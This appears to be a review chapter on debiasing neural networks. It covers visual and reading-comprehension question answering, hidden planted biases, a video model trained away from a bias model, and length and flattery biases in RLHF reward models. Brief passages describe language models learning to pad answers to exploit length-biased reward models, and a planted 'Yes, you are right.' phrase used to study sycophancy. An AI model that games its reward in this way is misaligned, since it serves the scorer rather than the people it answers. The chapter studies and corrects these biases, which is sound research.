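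They also trained a small network that took as input GQA's own list of the objects in each image, with their attributes and relations, instead of an object detector's output. Its validation accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. By comparison, LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of the questions whose right answer was in the tail, and to 42% when the tail was limited to much rarer answers.

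If the visual input is unclear, it is reasonable for a network to guess a common answer, such as the usual colour of a rose. A network that stops guessing won't identify the colour any better, but clear input makes the guess unnecessary. The network with perfect input learned from the same balanced questions as the others, so whatever bias remained in the data did not prevent it from learning to give rare answers.

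Wen and colleagues compared more recent methods on GQA-OOD. Methods that debias during training did about as well as an ordinary UpDn network or worse, even though the researchers could select them on a validation set with rare answers. On VQA-CP v2, these methods beat UpDn by a considerable margin, in one case about 20 points. Methods that adapt the network at test time, using unlabelled questions, were about level with UpDn on GQA-OOD, because they gained accuracy on questions with rare answers (the tail) but lost it on questions with common answers (the head).

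They also tested multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, without first training them on GQA-OOD's questions. These models, versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, were about as accurate as UpDn. A larger version of BLIP-2 was 3.5 points more accurate than a smaller one. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models, so we can infer little from these results about what multimodal models can do now.

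Their own system, VQA-CI, combines the two kinds of model. UpDn answers each question first. The system then reruns UpDn with a random image, and separately with a random question, and treats the original answer as biased if it stays the same in either case. It treats an answer as unreliable if UpDn's probabilities are spread over many answers, as measured by their entropy. It sends both biased and unreliable cases to the multimodal model, along with UpDn's five most probable answers and a caption of the image regions that UpDn attended to.

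The combination was about 9 points more accurate than BLIP-2 alone on the test set and about 11 points on the validation set. It keeps what UpDn has learned about which answers are plausible and has a model with broader training choose among them. RUBi with its branch removed does roughly the opposite, since it discards the part of the system that may have learned which answers are plausible. The test for bias flags a correct answer as biased if a randomly chosen image happens to have the same answer. This uses some extra computation but needn't cause an error, because the multimodal model can choose the same answer again.

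## Reading comprehension with little bias in the training data

Debiasing may not have helped on GQA-OOD because its balanced training set had little bias left to remove. Those experiments didn't vary the amount of bias, so they can't show whether this is the reason. Wu and colleagues compared reading-comprehension training sets with different amounts of bias. When they trained on the least biased set, debiasing hardly changed accuracy.

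### Combining four bias-only models

In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and the network predicts where it starts and ends. Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if both ends are exactly right. They trained their main network, BERT, separately on five datasets. SQuAD and HotpotQA have questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia text, and NewsQA has similar questions about news articles. Natural Questions has queries that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. They used six other datasets for the out-of-distribution test.

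The researchers suspected four biases and trained a bias-only model for each. The first model gets the question word, such as "who" or "when", in place of the whole question. The second gets only the sentence of the passage that most resembles the question (lexical overlap). The third gets the passage without any question, and the fourth is a small, shallow network meant to learn simple patterns that the others miss.

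Most questions in four of the five training sets contain at least one of these biases, so reducing the weight of all of them would waste much of the data. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the four models cautiously. The bias weight of a question is

F = min over k of (1 − EM_k / EM_t) × β_k

where EM_k is the accuracy of bias-only model k on the training set, and EM_t is that of a teacher network trained in the standard way. β_k is the probability that model k gives to the right position, or zero if its best guess is wrong. Suppose a bias-only model is right on 30% of the questions and the teacher on 60%. The factor in brackets is then 0.5, so a question that the model answers with a probability of 0.8 gets 0.4. If any of the other three models gets the question wrong, however, the minimum is zero and the question counts as unbiased.

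The factor in brackets shrinks as a bias becomes more common, so the method preserves training signal by subtracting less of a strong bias than of a moderate one. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary confidence regularisation against lexical overlap alone on Natural Questions, in-distribution accuracy fell by 5.3 points and out-of-distribution accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

They use F in two methods, both of which train the main network to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the labelled answers (distillation). The weighted loss multiplies each question's loss by 1 − F. Multi-bias confidence regularisation raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − F, as the single-bias version does with its own weight.

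### NewsQA: no benefit and little harm

The table gives the changes in accuracy compared with standard training, in percentage points, along with the share of training questions that the bias-only models answer correctly.

| Training set | At least one model right (%) | All four right (%) | Weighted loss, in-distribution | Weighted loss, out-of-distribution | Confidence reg., in-distribution | Confidence reg., out-of-distribution |
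|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.8 | 23.2 | +1.24 | +1.72 | +1.29 | +2.36 |
| HotpotQA | 74.5 | 6.9 | +1.00 | +0.57 | +0.99 | +0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 58.1 | 6.2 | +1.63 | +0.75 | +0.85 | +0.82 |
| SQuAD | 61.9 | 3.4 | +0.58 | +0.69 | +0.15 | +0.76 |
| NewsQA | 31.8 | 1.0 | −0.26 | +0.49 | +0.14 | −0.10 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the NewsQA results as confirming their prediction about mostly unbiased training data. Accuracy changed more on some individual test sets than it did on average. Confidence regularisation lowered it by 2.1 points on RACE, a set of exam questions, and the weighted loss raised it by 2.1 points on textbook questions. But the RACE test has only 674 questions, so the drop there amounts to 14 answers.

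Natural Questions has the largest share of questions with all four biases and gained the most from debiasing on out-of-distribution tests, while NewsQA has the smallest share and gained the least. The pattern does not hold between these extremes, where HotpotQA has twice SQuAD's share of such questions but gained less.

NewsQA is also a mild test, because the minimum in the formula makes F zero for roughly 99% of its questions, and on those both methods reduce to plain distillation. The experiment therefore shows little harm from a method that makes few corrections when bias is rare. It doesn't test what happens when a method subtracts a bias that isn't there, as RUBi did on digits without colour.

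Distillation may also explain some of the gains on the other training sets. When Wu and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with the labelled answers on Natural Questions, the weighted loss scored 1.95 points lower out of distribution, which more than erased its 1.72-point gain over standard training. They don't report distillation without any debiasing, so we can't tell how much the bias weights added. The weights did matter for confidence regularisation, which scored 1.34 points lower when they removed the factor that limits the subtraction of strong biases.

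### RelExt: a test set where the shortcuts work

Wu and colleagues also predicted that debiasing would bring no gain when the test set shares the training biases. This applies to RelExt, one of their six test sets, which has 2,948 synthetic questions about short pieces of Wikipedia text. On RelExt, the bias-only models trained on Natural Questions scored 57.6% with lexical overlap, 30.2% with the question word, 21.1% without the question and 19.7% with the shallow network. On the other five test sets, the lexical-overlap model scored between 14.6% and 25.9%, and the other three scored at most 12.7%.

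Models trained on Natural Questions scored 63.7% on RelExt without debiasing, 63.1% with the weighted loss and 64.0% with confidence regularisation. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with each of the other training sets and with all five together. The weighted loss lowered accuracy on RelExt in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and confidence regularisation lowered it in four. The drops were small but fairly consistent, while average accuracy over the six test sets usually rose.

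However, the bias-only models' high scores may not come entirely from shortcuts. Passages in RelExt average 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 243 to 681 in the other test sets. The lexical-overlap model receives only one sentence, which may be most of such a short passage, so it could find the answer through ordinary reading comprehension. In either case, a network loses accuracy on RelExt if it learns to rely less on something that works there, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that its reading comprehension is worse in general.

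### Measuring reliance on a shortcut directly

A network's accuracy on a new dataset reflects both its use of a shortcut and every other difference between the datasets. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) tries to isolate the shortcut's effect. It splits the SQuAD validation set in two by a feature, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, and compares a network's accuracy on the two groups. If the network is much more accurate when the answer is close to a question word, it probably relies on that closeness.

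To guard against chance, they draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and measure the gap between the lower end of the better group's range and the upper end of the worse group's. They set the dividing line where this gap is largest, which is at seven words for distance.

Some gaps may exist because one group of questions is harder. The researchers estimated this by scoring SQuAD's human annotators against each other. People did 13.6 points worse on questions with long answers, where it is harder to agree on the exact boundaries. BERT's gap for answer length was similar, at 12.5 points, so it is not evidence of a shortcut. For distance, BERT's gap was 8.6 points and the human gap was 0.3, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut.

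They then trained BERT on SQuAD to remove six such features, one at a time, with three methods. These were confidence regularisation, Learned-Mixin with its entropy penalty, and resampling, which repeats questions from the rarer group until both groups are equally common. The out-of-distribution tests were AdversarialQA (questions written to fool a model), Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They were scored by F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. The table shows averages over the six features.

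| Training | Gap between groups (points) | Accuracy on the harder group (%) | Out-of-distribution change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.45 |
| Learned-Mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.33 |
| Human annotators | 2.6 | 79.8 | – |

Learned-Mixin reduced the average gap most but had the worst out-of-distribution results, while confidence regularisation had the best results and barely changed the gap. When confidence regularisation targeted distance, the gap grew from 8.6 to 9.7 points, but F1 rose by 2.8 points on average and by 7.5 on Natural Questions. Only resampling narrowed the gap for all six features.

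Mikula and colleagues warn that a narrower gap is not always an improvement, because a network can also close it by getting worse on the easier group. This seems to have happened with Learned-Mixin. About four-fifths of its total reduction came from answer length, where the gap shrank from 12.5 to 0.9 points even though people have a larger gap than BERT. Accuracy on long-answer questions rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%, so accuracy on short-answer questions must have fallen by about ten points.

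Learned-Mixin's large losses may also be partly due to its settings. Mikula and colleagues used a full-sized BERT as the bias-only model, and it often gave the right answer a probability close to 1. They found that this pushed the main network to avoid correct answers on biased questions, so they scaled the probabilities down. They tuned the scale and the entropy penalty only on the distance bias. Learned-Mixin lost about 1.3 points out of distribution when it targeted distance, but 8.2 when it targeted words shared by the question and the passage. Each result comes from a single training run.

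### Why accuracy can rise without less reliance

Mikula and colleagues suspected that the test datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. To check, they trained a larger network, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset and measured its gaps on the SQuAD validation questions. The gap for distance was 4.8 points after training on SQuAD, 3.6 after Natural Questions, 5.2 after TriviaQA and 1.7 after AdversarialQA. Each bias that networks learn from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one of the other datasets.

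On a test that shares the training data's bias, relying more on a shortcut can raise accuracy. A shared bias is also hard to discover by comparing datasets. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, points out that such comparisons need at least one dataset without the pattern, which is rare when the datasets' creators used the same annotation procedures.

Shared shortcuts explain why relying less on a known bias might not improve out-of-distribution accuracy, but they don't fully explain why confidence regularisation gained so much. Distillation is again a possible cause, since it had helped on HANS even without a bias-only model, but Mikula and colleagues did not test it separately.

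Making networks more sensitive to their input doesn't guarantee better results on new data either. Question-answering networks often answer confidently and correctly even when the passage or question has been altered so badly that people can't answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa trained networks to be unsure in such cases (*Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022). The networks became sensitive to all four kinds of alteration tested, but their out-of-distribution accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell.

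### Debiasing towards a hidden bias

On the seven-bias digits, removing one labelled bias often left networks relying on the others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, looked for the same effect in language tasks by planting two biases in the training data. The debiasing method uses information about the first (the targeted bias) but not the second (the hidden bias). Because the researchers built the data, they could make the biases independent of each other and of the real task.

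In one task, the network decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". For the targeted bias, "hate" becomes "like" in some matching pairs and "love" in some non-matching pairs. For the hidden bias, both sentences in a matching pair open with the same extra phrase, such as "What we think", while those in a non-matching pair open with different phrases. Two other tasks use English sentences and three use pairs of number sequences.

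They trained BERT with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation, and measured how often its answers agreed with each bias. Agreement of 50% means the bias has no influence. With standard training, the networks agreed with the targeted bias on 85% to 99% of examples. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced this to between 47% and 50%, so both methods would have passed a test for the targeted bias. The table shows the percentage agreement with the hidden bias, averaged over five runs. The second column gives the standard network's accuracy on examples with neither bias, where guessing scores about 50%.

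| Task | Accuracy without biases | Standard | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 94.5 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| Compare two sums | 83.0 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Test sums for divisibility | 49.9 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 |
| Synonym or antonym | 67.6 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 100.0 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 |
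| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 50.2 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden bias in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation reduced it in three of the six, although the paper describes the increase as consistent across methods. Reliance increased most where the network had not learned the task. In the divisibility and pronoun tasks, standard accuracy without the biases was at chance, so once the targeted bias was gone, the network had only the hidden one to use. Ravichander and colleagues found largely similar behaviour in a newer network, DeBERTa-large, on the three English tasks.

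The pronoun task shows how misleading a single test score could be. The reweighted network followed the hidden bias every time. If the targeted bias carried no information in the test, this network would score 100% on questions where the hidden bias is always right and 0% where it is always wrong, compared with about 73% and 27% for the standard network. With neither bias present, the two networks score 51.1% and 50.2%. Debiasing would therefore appear to help a lot, hurt a lot or make little difference, depending on how the hidden bias relates to the correct answers in the test, which nobody had checked.

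The researchers also removed the hidden bias from the training data, leaving only the bias that the methods were given. Accuracy on unbiased examples then rose clearly on only one task, comparing two numbers, where reweighting and the product of experts raised it from 86.7% to about 95%. Accuracy stayed at chance on the divisibility task, and the product of experts lowered it from 85.3% to 69.8% on the task of comparing sums. Removing every shortcut doesn't ensure that a network will learn the task, and subtracting a bias can lower accuracy even when the bias is fully described.

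These planted biases are stronger and cleaner than real ones. On SQuAD, Mikula and colleagues also found that removing one bias tended to strengthen the others, but the gap grew by an average of only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

### Reading a change in test accuracy

Given these experiments, a rise in out-of-distribution accuracy is weak evidence that a network has become less biased. The rise may come from distillation, from a shortcut that the test shares with the training data, or from greater reliance on a bias that the method didn't target. A fall may mean that the method subtracted too much, or that it removed a shortcut that works on the test, as probably happened on RelExt.

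Out-of-distribution tests differ greatly in how well they reveal reliance on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on each of several datasets, and again by their average reliance on five known shortcuts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA, which uses search-engine snippets, and 0.09 for Natural Questions. The in-distribution test on SQuAD reached 0.70, so it revealed reliance on shortcuts better than SearchQA or Natural Questions did. Confidence regularisation made its largest gains on Natural Questions in the experiments of Mikula and colleagues, so those gains are almost no evidence about reliance on shortcuts.

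With only ten models, reversing the order of about one pair accounts for the difference between 0.75 and 0.70. Even a ranking that matches fairly well overall can be wrong at the top, where it matters most. Štefánik and colleagues found that picking the best model by its score on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean choosing one whose average reliance on shortcuts was 23% higher.

The problem also occurs outside reading comprehension. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that standard training often scores highest on popular out-of-distribution benchmarks because many of them contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched benchmarks for subsets where shortcuts are harmful and found that averaging can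 hide these shifts.

Results are easier to interpret when questions where a shortcut works are scored separately from those where it fails, as with the head and tail scores on GQA-OOD, but this requires knowing the shortcut. In the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues, splitting the test by the targeted bias would not have revealed that the network had started relying on the hidden bias.

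## Bias models in the training of language models

The networks in the earlier experiments choose an answer from a list or mark it in a passage, whereas a generative language model writes its answer one token at a time. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it correct ones to copy. Researchers have used bias models to steer the language model and to correct the reward model that scores its answers.

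### Questions that need no reasoning

In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts video and text, away from a shortcut in its training questions. (They are not the team that ran the reading-comprehension experiments.) The questions come from CLEVRER, a dataset of computer-generated videos of colliding objects that includes a log of every collision.

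CLEVRER's counterfactual questions ask what would happen if one object were removed. Some require inference. For example, if a cube keeps a cylinder from hitting a sphere, removing the cube causes a collision that isn't in the video. In other cases, the right answer is an event that does happen in the video, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring the removal. Wu and colleagues call these questions observational and classify 74.0% of the 18,473 training questions this way.

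Ordinary reinforcement learning on 1,000 of the questions lowered the model's accuracy on inferential answer options from 73.9% to 63.1% but did not lower its accuracy on observational ones.

To build the bias model, the researchers first used the collision log to find 12,191 questions whose correct answer is visible in the video. They then deleted the condition from each question, so that "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" became "Which event will happen?", and trained the original model on 500 of these shortened questions. The resulting model describes the video and disregards hypothetical changes. The method is explicit because the researchers specify the shortcut when they filter the questions.

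### A reward for differing from the bias model

The baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes eight answers and a rule scores them. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. GRPO maximises

reward term − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' probabilities are, and β sets its strength. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point.

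Wu and colleagues replace the starting model with the frozen bias model and reverse the sign:

reward term + β × KL(π‖π_bias)

The model now gains by answering correctly and also by differing from the bias model. They call the method VideoThinker.

The bias model has the same role as the bias-only model in a classifier ensemble, but it shares the main model's design and receives the whole video and question, so only its training makes it biased. It resembles the full copy of the main network that did badly on digits without colour in this respect. The bias model can recognise objects and collisions and write sentences, all of which the main model also needs to do.

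A simplified case shows what the method subtracts. Suppose each answer is a single token with reward R. The objective is then highest when the model always gives the answer with the largest value of

R − β × log π_bias

A product of experts also leads the main model to subtract the logarithm of the bias model's probability, and β acts much like the gate in Learned-Mixin. VideoThinker has an advantage, though, because its reward depends on the answer the main model gives alone. The main model therefore can't leave part of the task to the bias model, as RUBi's main network apparently did on GQA-OOD.

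However, the bonus for unlikely answers has no upper limit. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then at β = 0.1 a wrong answer scores higher in total once the bias model assigns it a probability about 22,000 times lower than the right one's. A language model has many tokens that improbable, most of them nonsense in context. At β = 0.01, the factor would have to be about 10⁴³. Training for 500 small steps doesn't reach this optimum, but the method can subtract too much of the bias. The greedy ensemble can reduce an example's weight to zero but never rewards a wrong answer.

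### Gains on six benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in percent. VideoRFT is another model of the same size, trained on 110,000 examples; GRPO and VideoThinker used 1,000. CLEVRER, MMVU and Video-Holmes test reasoning, and the other three test general video understanding.

| Model | CLEVRER | MMVU | Video-Holmes | MVBench | TempCompass | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 49.6 | 30.0 | 52.0 |
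| GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 54.9 | 41.4 | 50.3 |
| VideoRFT | 59.3 | 55.1 | 33.0 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 45.4 |
| VideoThinker | 79.1 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 52.4 |

VideoThinker beat GRPO on every benchmark, including the general ones, where ignoring a hypothetical condition is not the main difficulty, so the method did no visible harm outside its target. It is less clear why it helped on the general benchmarks. Accuracy on TempCompass more than doubled after training on 1,000 questions about colliding shapes, so part of that gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. On VideoMME, the gain over the original model was only 0.4 points.

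The CLEVRER score is also hard to interpret. About 90% of the answer options in the earlier diagnostic test were observational, and a single overall score doesn't show whether accuracy on inferential options recovered.

### How much comes from the repulsion

Wu and colleagues also varied the reference model, the direction of the push and its strength:

| Training | CLEVRER | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, towards the original model | 64.9 | 52.0 |
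| Away from the original model | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Away from VideoRFT | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Towards the bias model | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Away from the bias model, β = 0.001 | 72.8 | 55.5 |
| Away from the bias model, β = 0.01 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Away from the bias model, β = 0.1 | 62.2 | 58.4 |

Pulling the model towards the bias model, the opposite of debiasing, still raised CLEVRER accuracy by 9.4 points over GRPO, about two-thirds of VideoThinker's 14.2-point gain. The MMVU results are better evidence for VideoThinker, because accuracy there rose by more than 1.3 points only when the model was pushed away from the bias model.

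The comparison lacks a version of GRPO with no KL term at all. The weakest repulsion comes close to one, and it produced over half of the gain on CLEVRER and about three-quarters of the gain on MMVU. Much of the improvement may therefore come from no longer holding the model near its starting point. (The paper's main text gives β as 0.01 and its supplement as 0.001. The headline scores match 0.01.)

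At β = 0.1, CLEVRER accuracy fell below GRPO's, while MMVU accuracy was at its highest. Wu and colleagues suggest that strong repulsion made the model unlearn useful knowledge, such as how collisions work, which would be bias over-estimation. But CLEVRER accuracy would also fall if the model gave up a shortcut that works for most CLEVRER questions, and this would fit the rise on MMVU. Separate scores for the two kinds of question could show which explanation is right, since giving up the shortcut should lower only the observational score.

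The method also helped when the training questions came from another video dataset and only 1.9% of them were inferential. It averaged 52.3% accuracy there, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, VideoThinker scored 2.9 points above VideoRFT on MVBench and tied with it on TempCompass.

### Length bias in reward models

A rule can check a multiple-choice answer but not advice or an explanation. For open-ended answers, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. Its loss for a pair is

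−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The language model then trains to earn high scores. If people mostly preferred the longer answer, the reward model can learn to score length, and the language model learns to pad.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce length bias in a reward model. Their main expert had seven billion parameters and their bias-only expert had 560 million. They gave the small expert a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning, so that it would learn simple patterns such as length. The two experts trained together on their combined output, so the main one learned less from answer pairs that the small one already ranked correctly. Only the main expert scored answers during reinforcement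 learning.

With one starting model, training with the debiased reward model produced answers about 15% shorter on average than training with an ordinary reward model. Human judges preferred the debiased version 57.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell for all three reward models tested, in one case only from 0.26 to 0.24.

The bias-only expert probably learned more than length. It picked the preferred answer about 66.7% of the time, within a percentage point of the main expert. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longer answer is right for only 58% of pairs in a subset of the same data. The product of experts may have subtracted some real signs of quality too. Nothing in the design refers to length directly, which also makes it closer to an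 implicit method than most bias ensembles.

Zhao and colleagues properly restrict their bias model by giving it only the number of tokens. It learns to predict the reward from length, and they then train the reward model with a penalty for correlating with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would not have matched it. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where people preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. When the reward model was used to choose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

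### When people want the longer answer

Length differs from the colour of a digit's background in that it can matter to the task. Someone who asks for a thorough explanation may be right to prefer the longer one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that removing the preference for length made reward models less accurate. They compared a standard model with one trained on length-balanced data and with ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. The figures are percentages, apart from the correlations:

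| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Errors, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 0.51 | 64.2 | 19.5 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 46.6 | 30.5 |

Both debiasing methods more than doubled the errors on pairs where the preferred answer was at least as long as the other. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and describe the result as overcorrection. But the label is based only on which answer was longer, not on whether people chose it for its length, so some of the new errors may come from removing a cue that happened to predict the preferred answer. The slightly negative correlations do suggest that the methods overcorrected slightly.

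The language models trained with these reward models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a model trained on the standard rewards. ODIN's model won 26% of comparisons and lost 40% on length-sensitive questions, but won 30% and lost 22% on the rest. Training with balanced data cut the average answer from 261 tokens to 125, and that model won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. GPT-4o may favour long answers, which would exaggerate these losses.

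ALBM, the method that Bu and colleagues propose, keeps the length score and lets the question decide how much it counts:

reward = quality + w(question) × length score

In classifier ensembles, adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the shortcut for every input. Here the weight w can vary with the input, so it can be large for a request for detail and small for a factual question. ALBM was more accurate than the other two debiasing methods in every comparison, but less accurate than standard training on a set of programming questions and with two other base models.

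### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, and the correct solution was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a long correct one.

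Fein and colleagues correct this inside the finished network. They average the difference between its internal activations for padded and concise solutions, which gives a direction p, and remove that direction from each activation h:

h − α(p·h)p

At α = 1, this removes the information along p, so the same correction works whether the model was rewarding length or penalising it. The correction narrowed the gaps and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

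The same technique can subtract too much. When it was used against a preference for confident wording, the correlation between the confidence one model favoured and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 even at α = 1.

How much to subtract depends on the bias already present. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) reports that its correction of finished scores changes strongly biased models a lot and weakly biased ones only slightly. *CoLD* (2025), a method for scoring steps of mathematical reasoning, combines a learned estimate of the bias with a fixed penalty for length, in case the estimate becomes unreliable on very long steps.

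### Comparisons of explicit and implicit methods

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) partially compares explicit and implicit debiasing of reward models. It tests the explicit method it proposes, DIR, against several others, including InfoRM, which is implicit. DIR trains a classifier to tell from the reward model's features which answer is longer, and penalises the reward model for features that let the classifier succeed. InfoRM compresses the features in general, without using any information about the specific bias. Skywork, an openly available reward model, is a baseline.

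The table shows the resulting language models' length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against an older version of GPT-4. The two columns are for different starting models.

| Reward model | Told about length? | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3 SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | No debiasing | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| Product of experts | Not directly | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| InfoRM | No | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| ALBM | Yes | 10.6 | 5.1 |
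| DIR | Yes | 19.7 | 5.5 |

Only DIR beat Skywork with both starting models. The product of experts and InfoRM scored below Skywork both times, by similar amounts. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so methods that assume a preference for longer answers may have corrected for the wrong bias.

DIR can also overcorrect. Raising its penalty strength from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy part, where simple cues often work. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell considerably.

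Li and colleagues also planted a bias towards flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to some training answers, more often to the preferred ones. In the test, they added the phrase to the rejected answers. When 40% of the training answers contained the phrase, and 70% of those were preferred, standard training scored 82.6% and InfoRM 87.2%. DIR, which unlike InfoRM is given information about the bias, scored only slightly higher, at 88.6%. When 20% of the training answers contained the phrase, InfoRM did better than DIR (86.6% against 85.1%).

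Correcting length and flattery biases together reduced both compared with standard training, but reduced each less than correcting it alone. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting only one bias redirects training pressure towards others, much as classifiers relied on a hidden bias once they could no longer use the targeted one.

No study appears to compare explicit and implicit debiasing in generative models that researchers debias directly. Wu and colleagues compare VideoThinker with GRPO and other video models, but not with any implicit debiasing method. It is therefore unknown whether a method that uses neither collision logs nor a purpose-built bias model could match VideoThinker's results.
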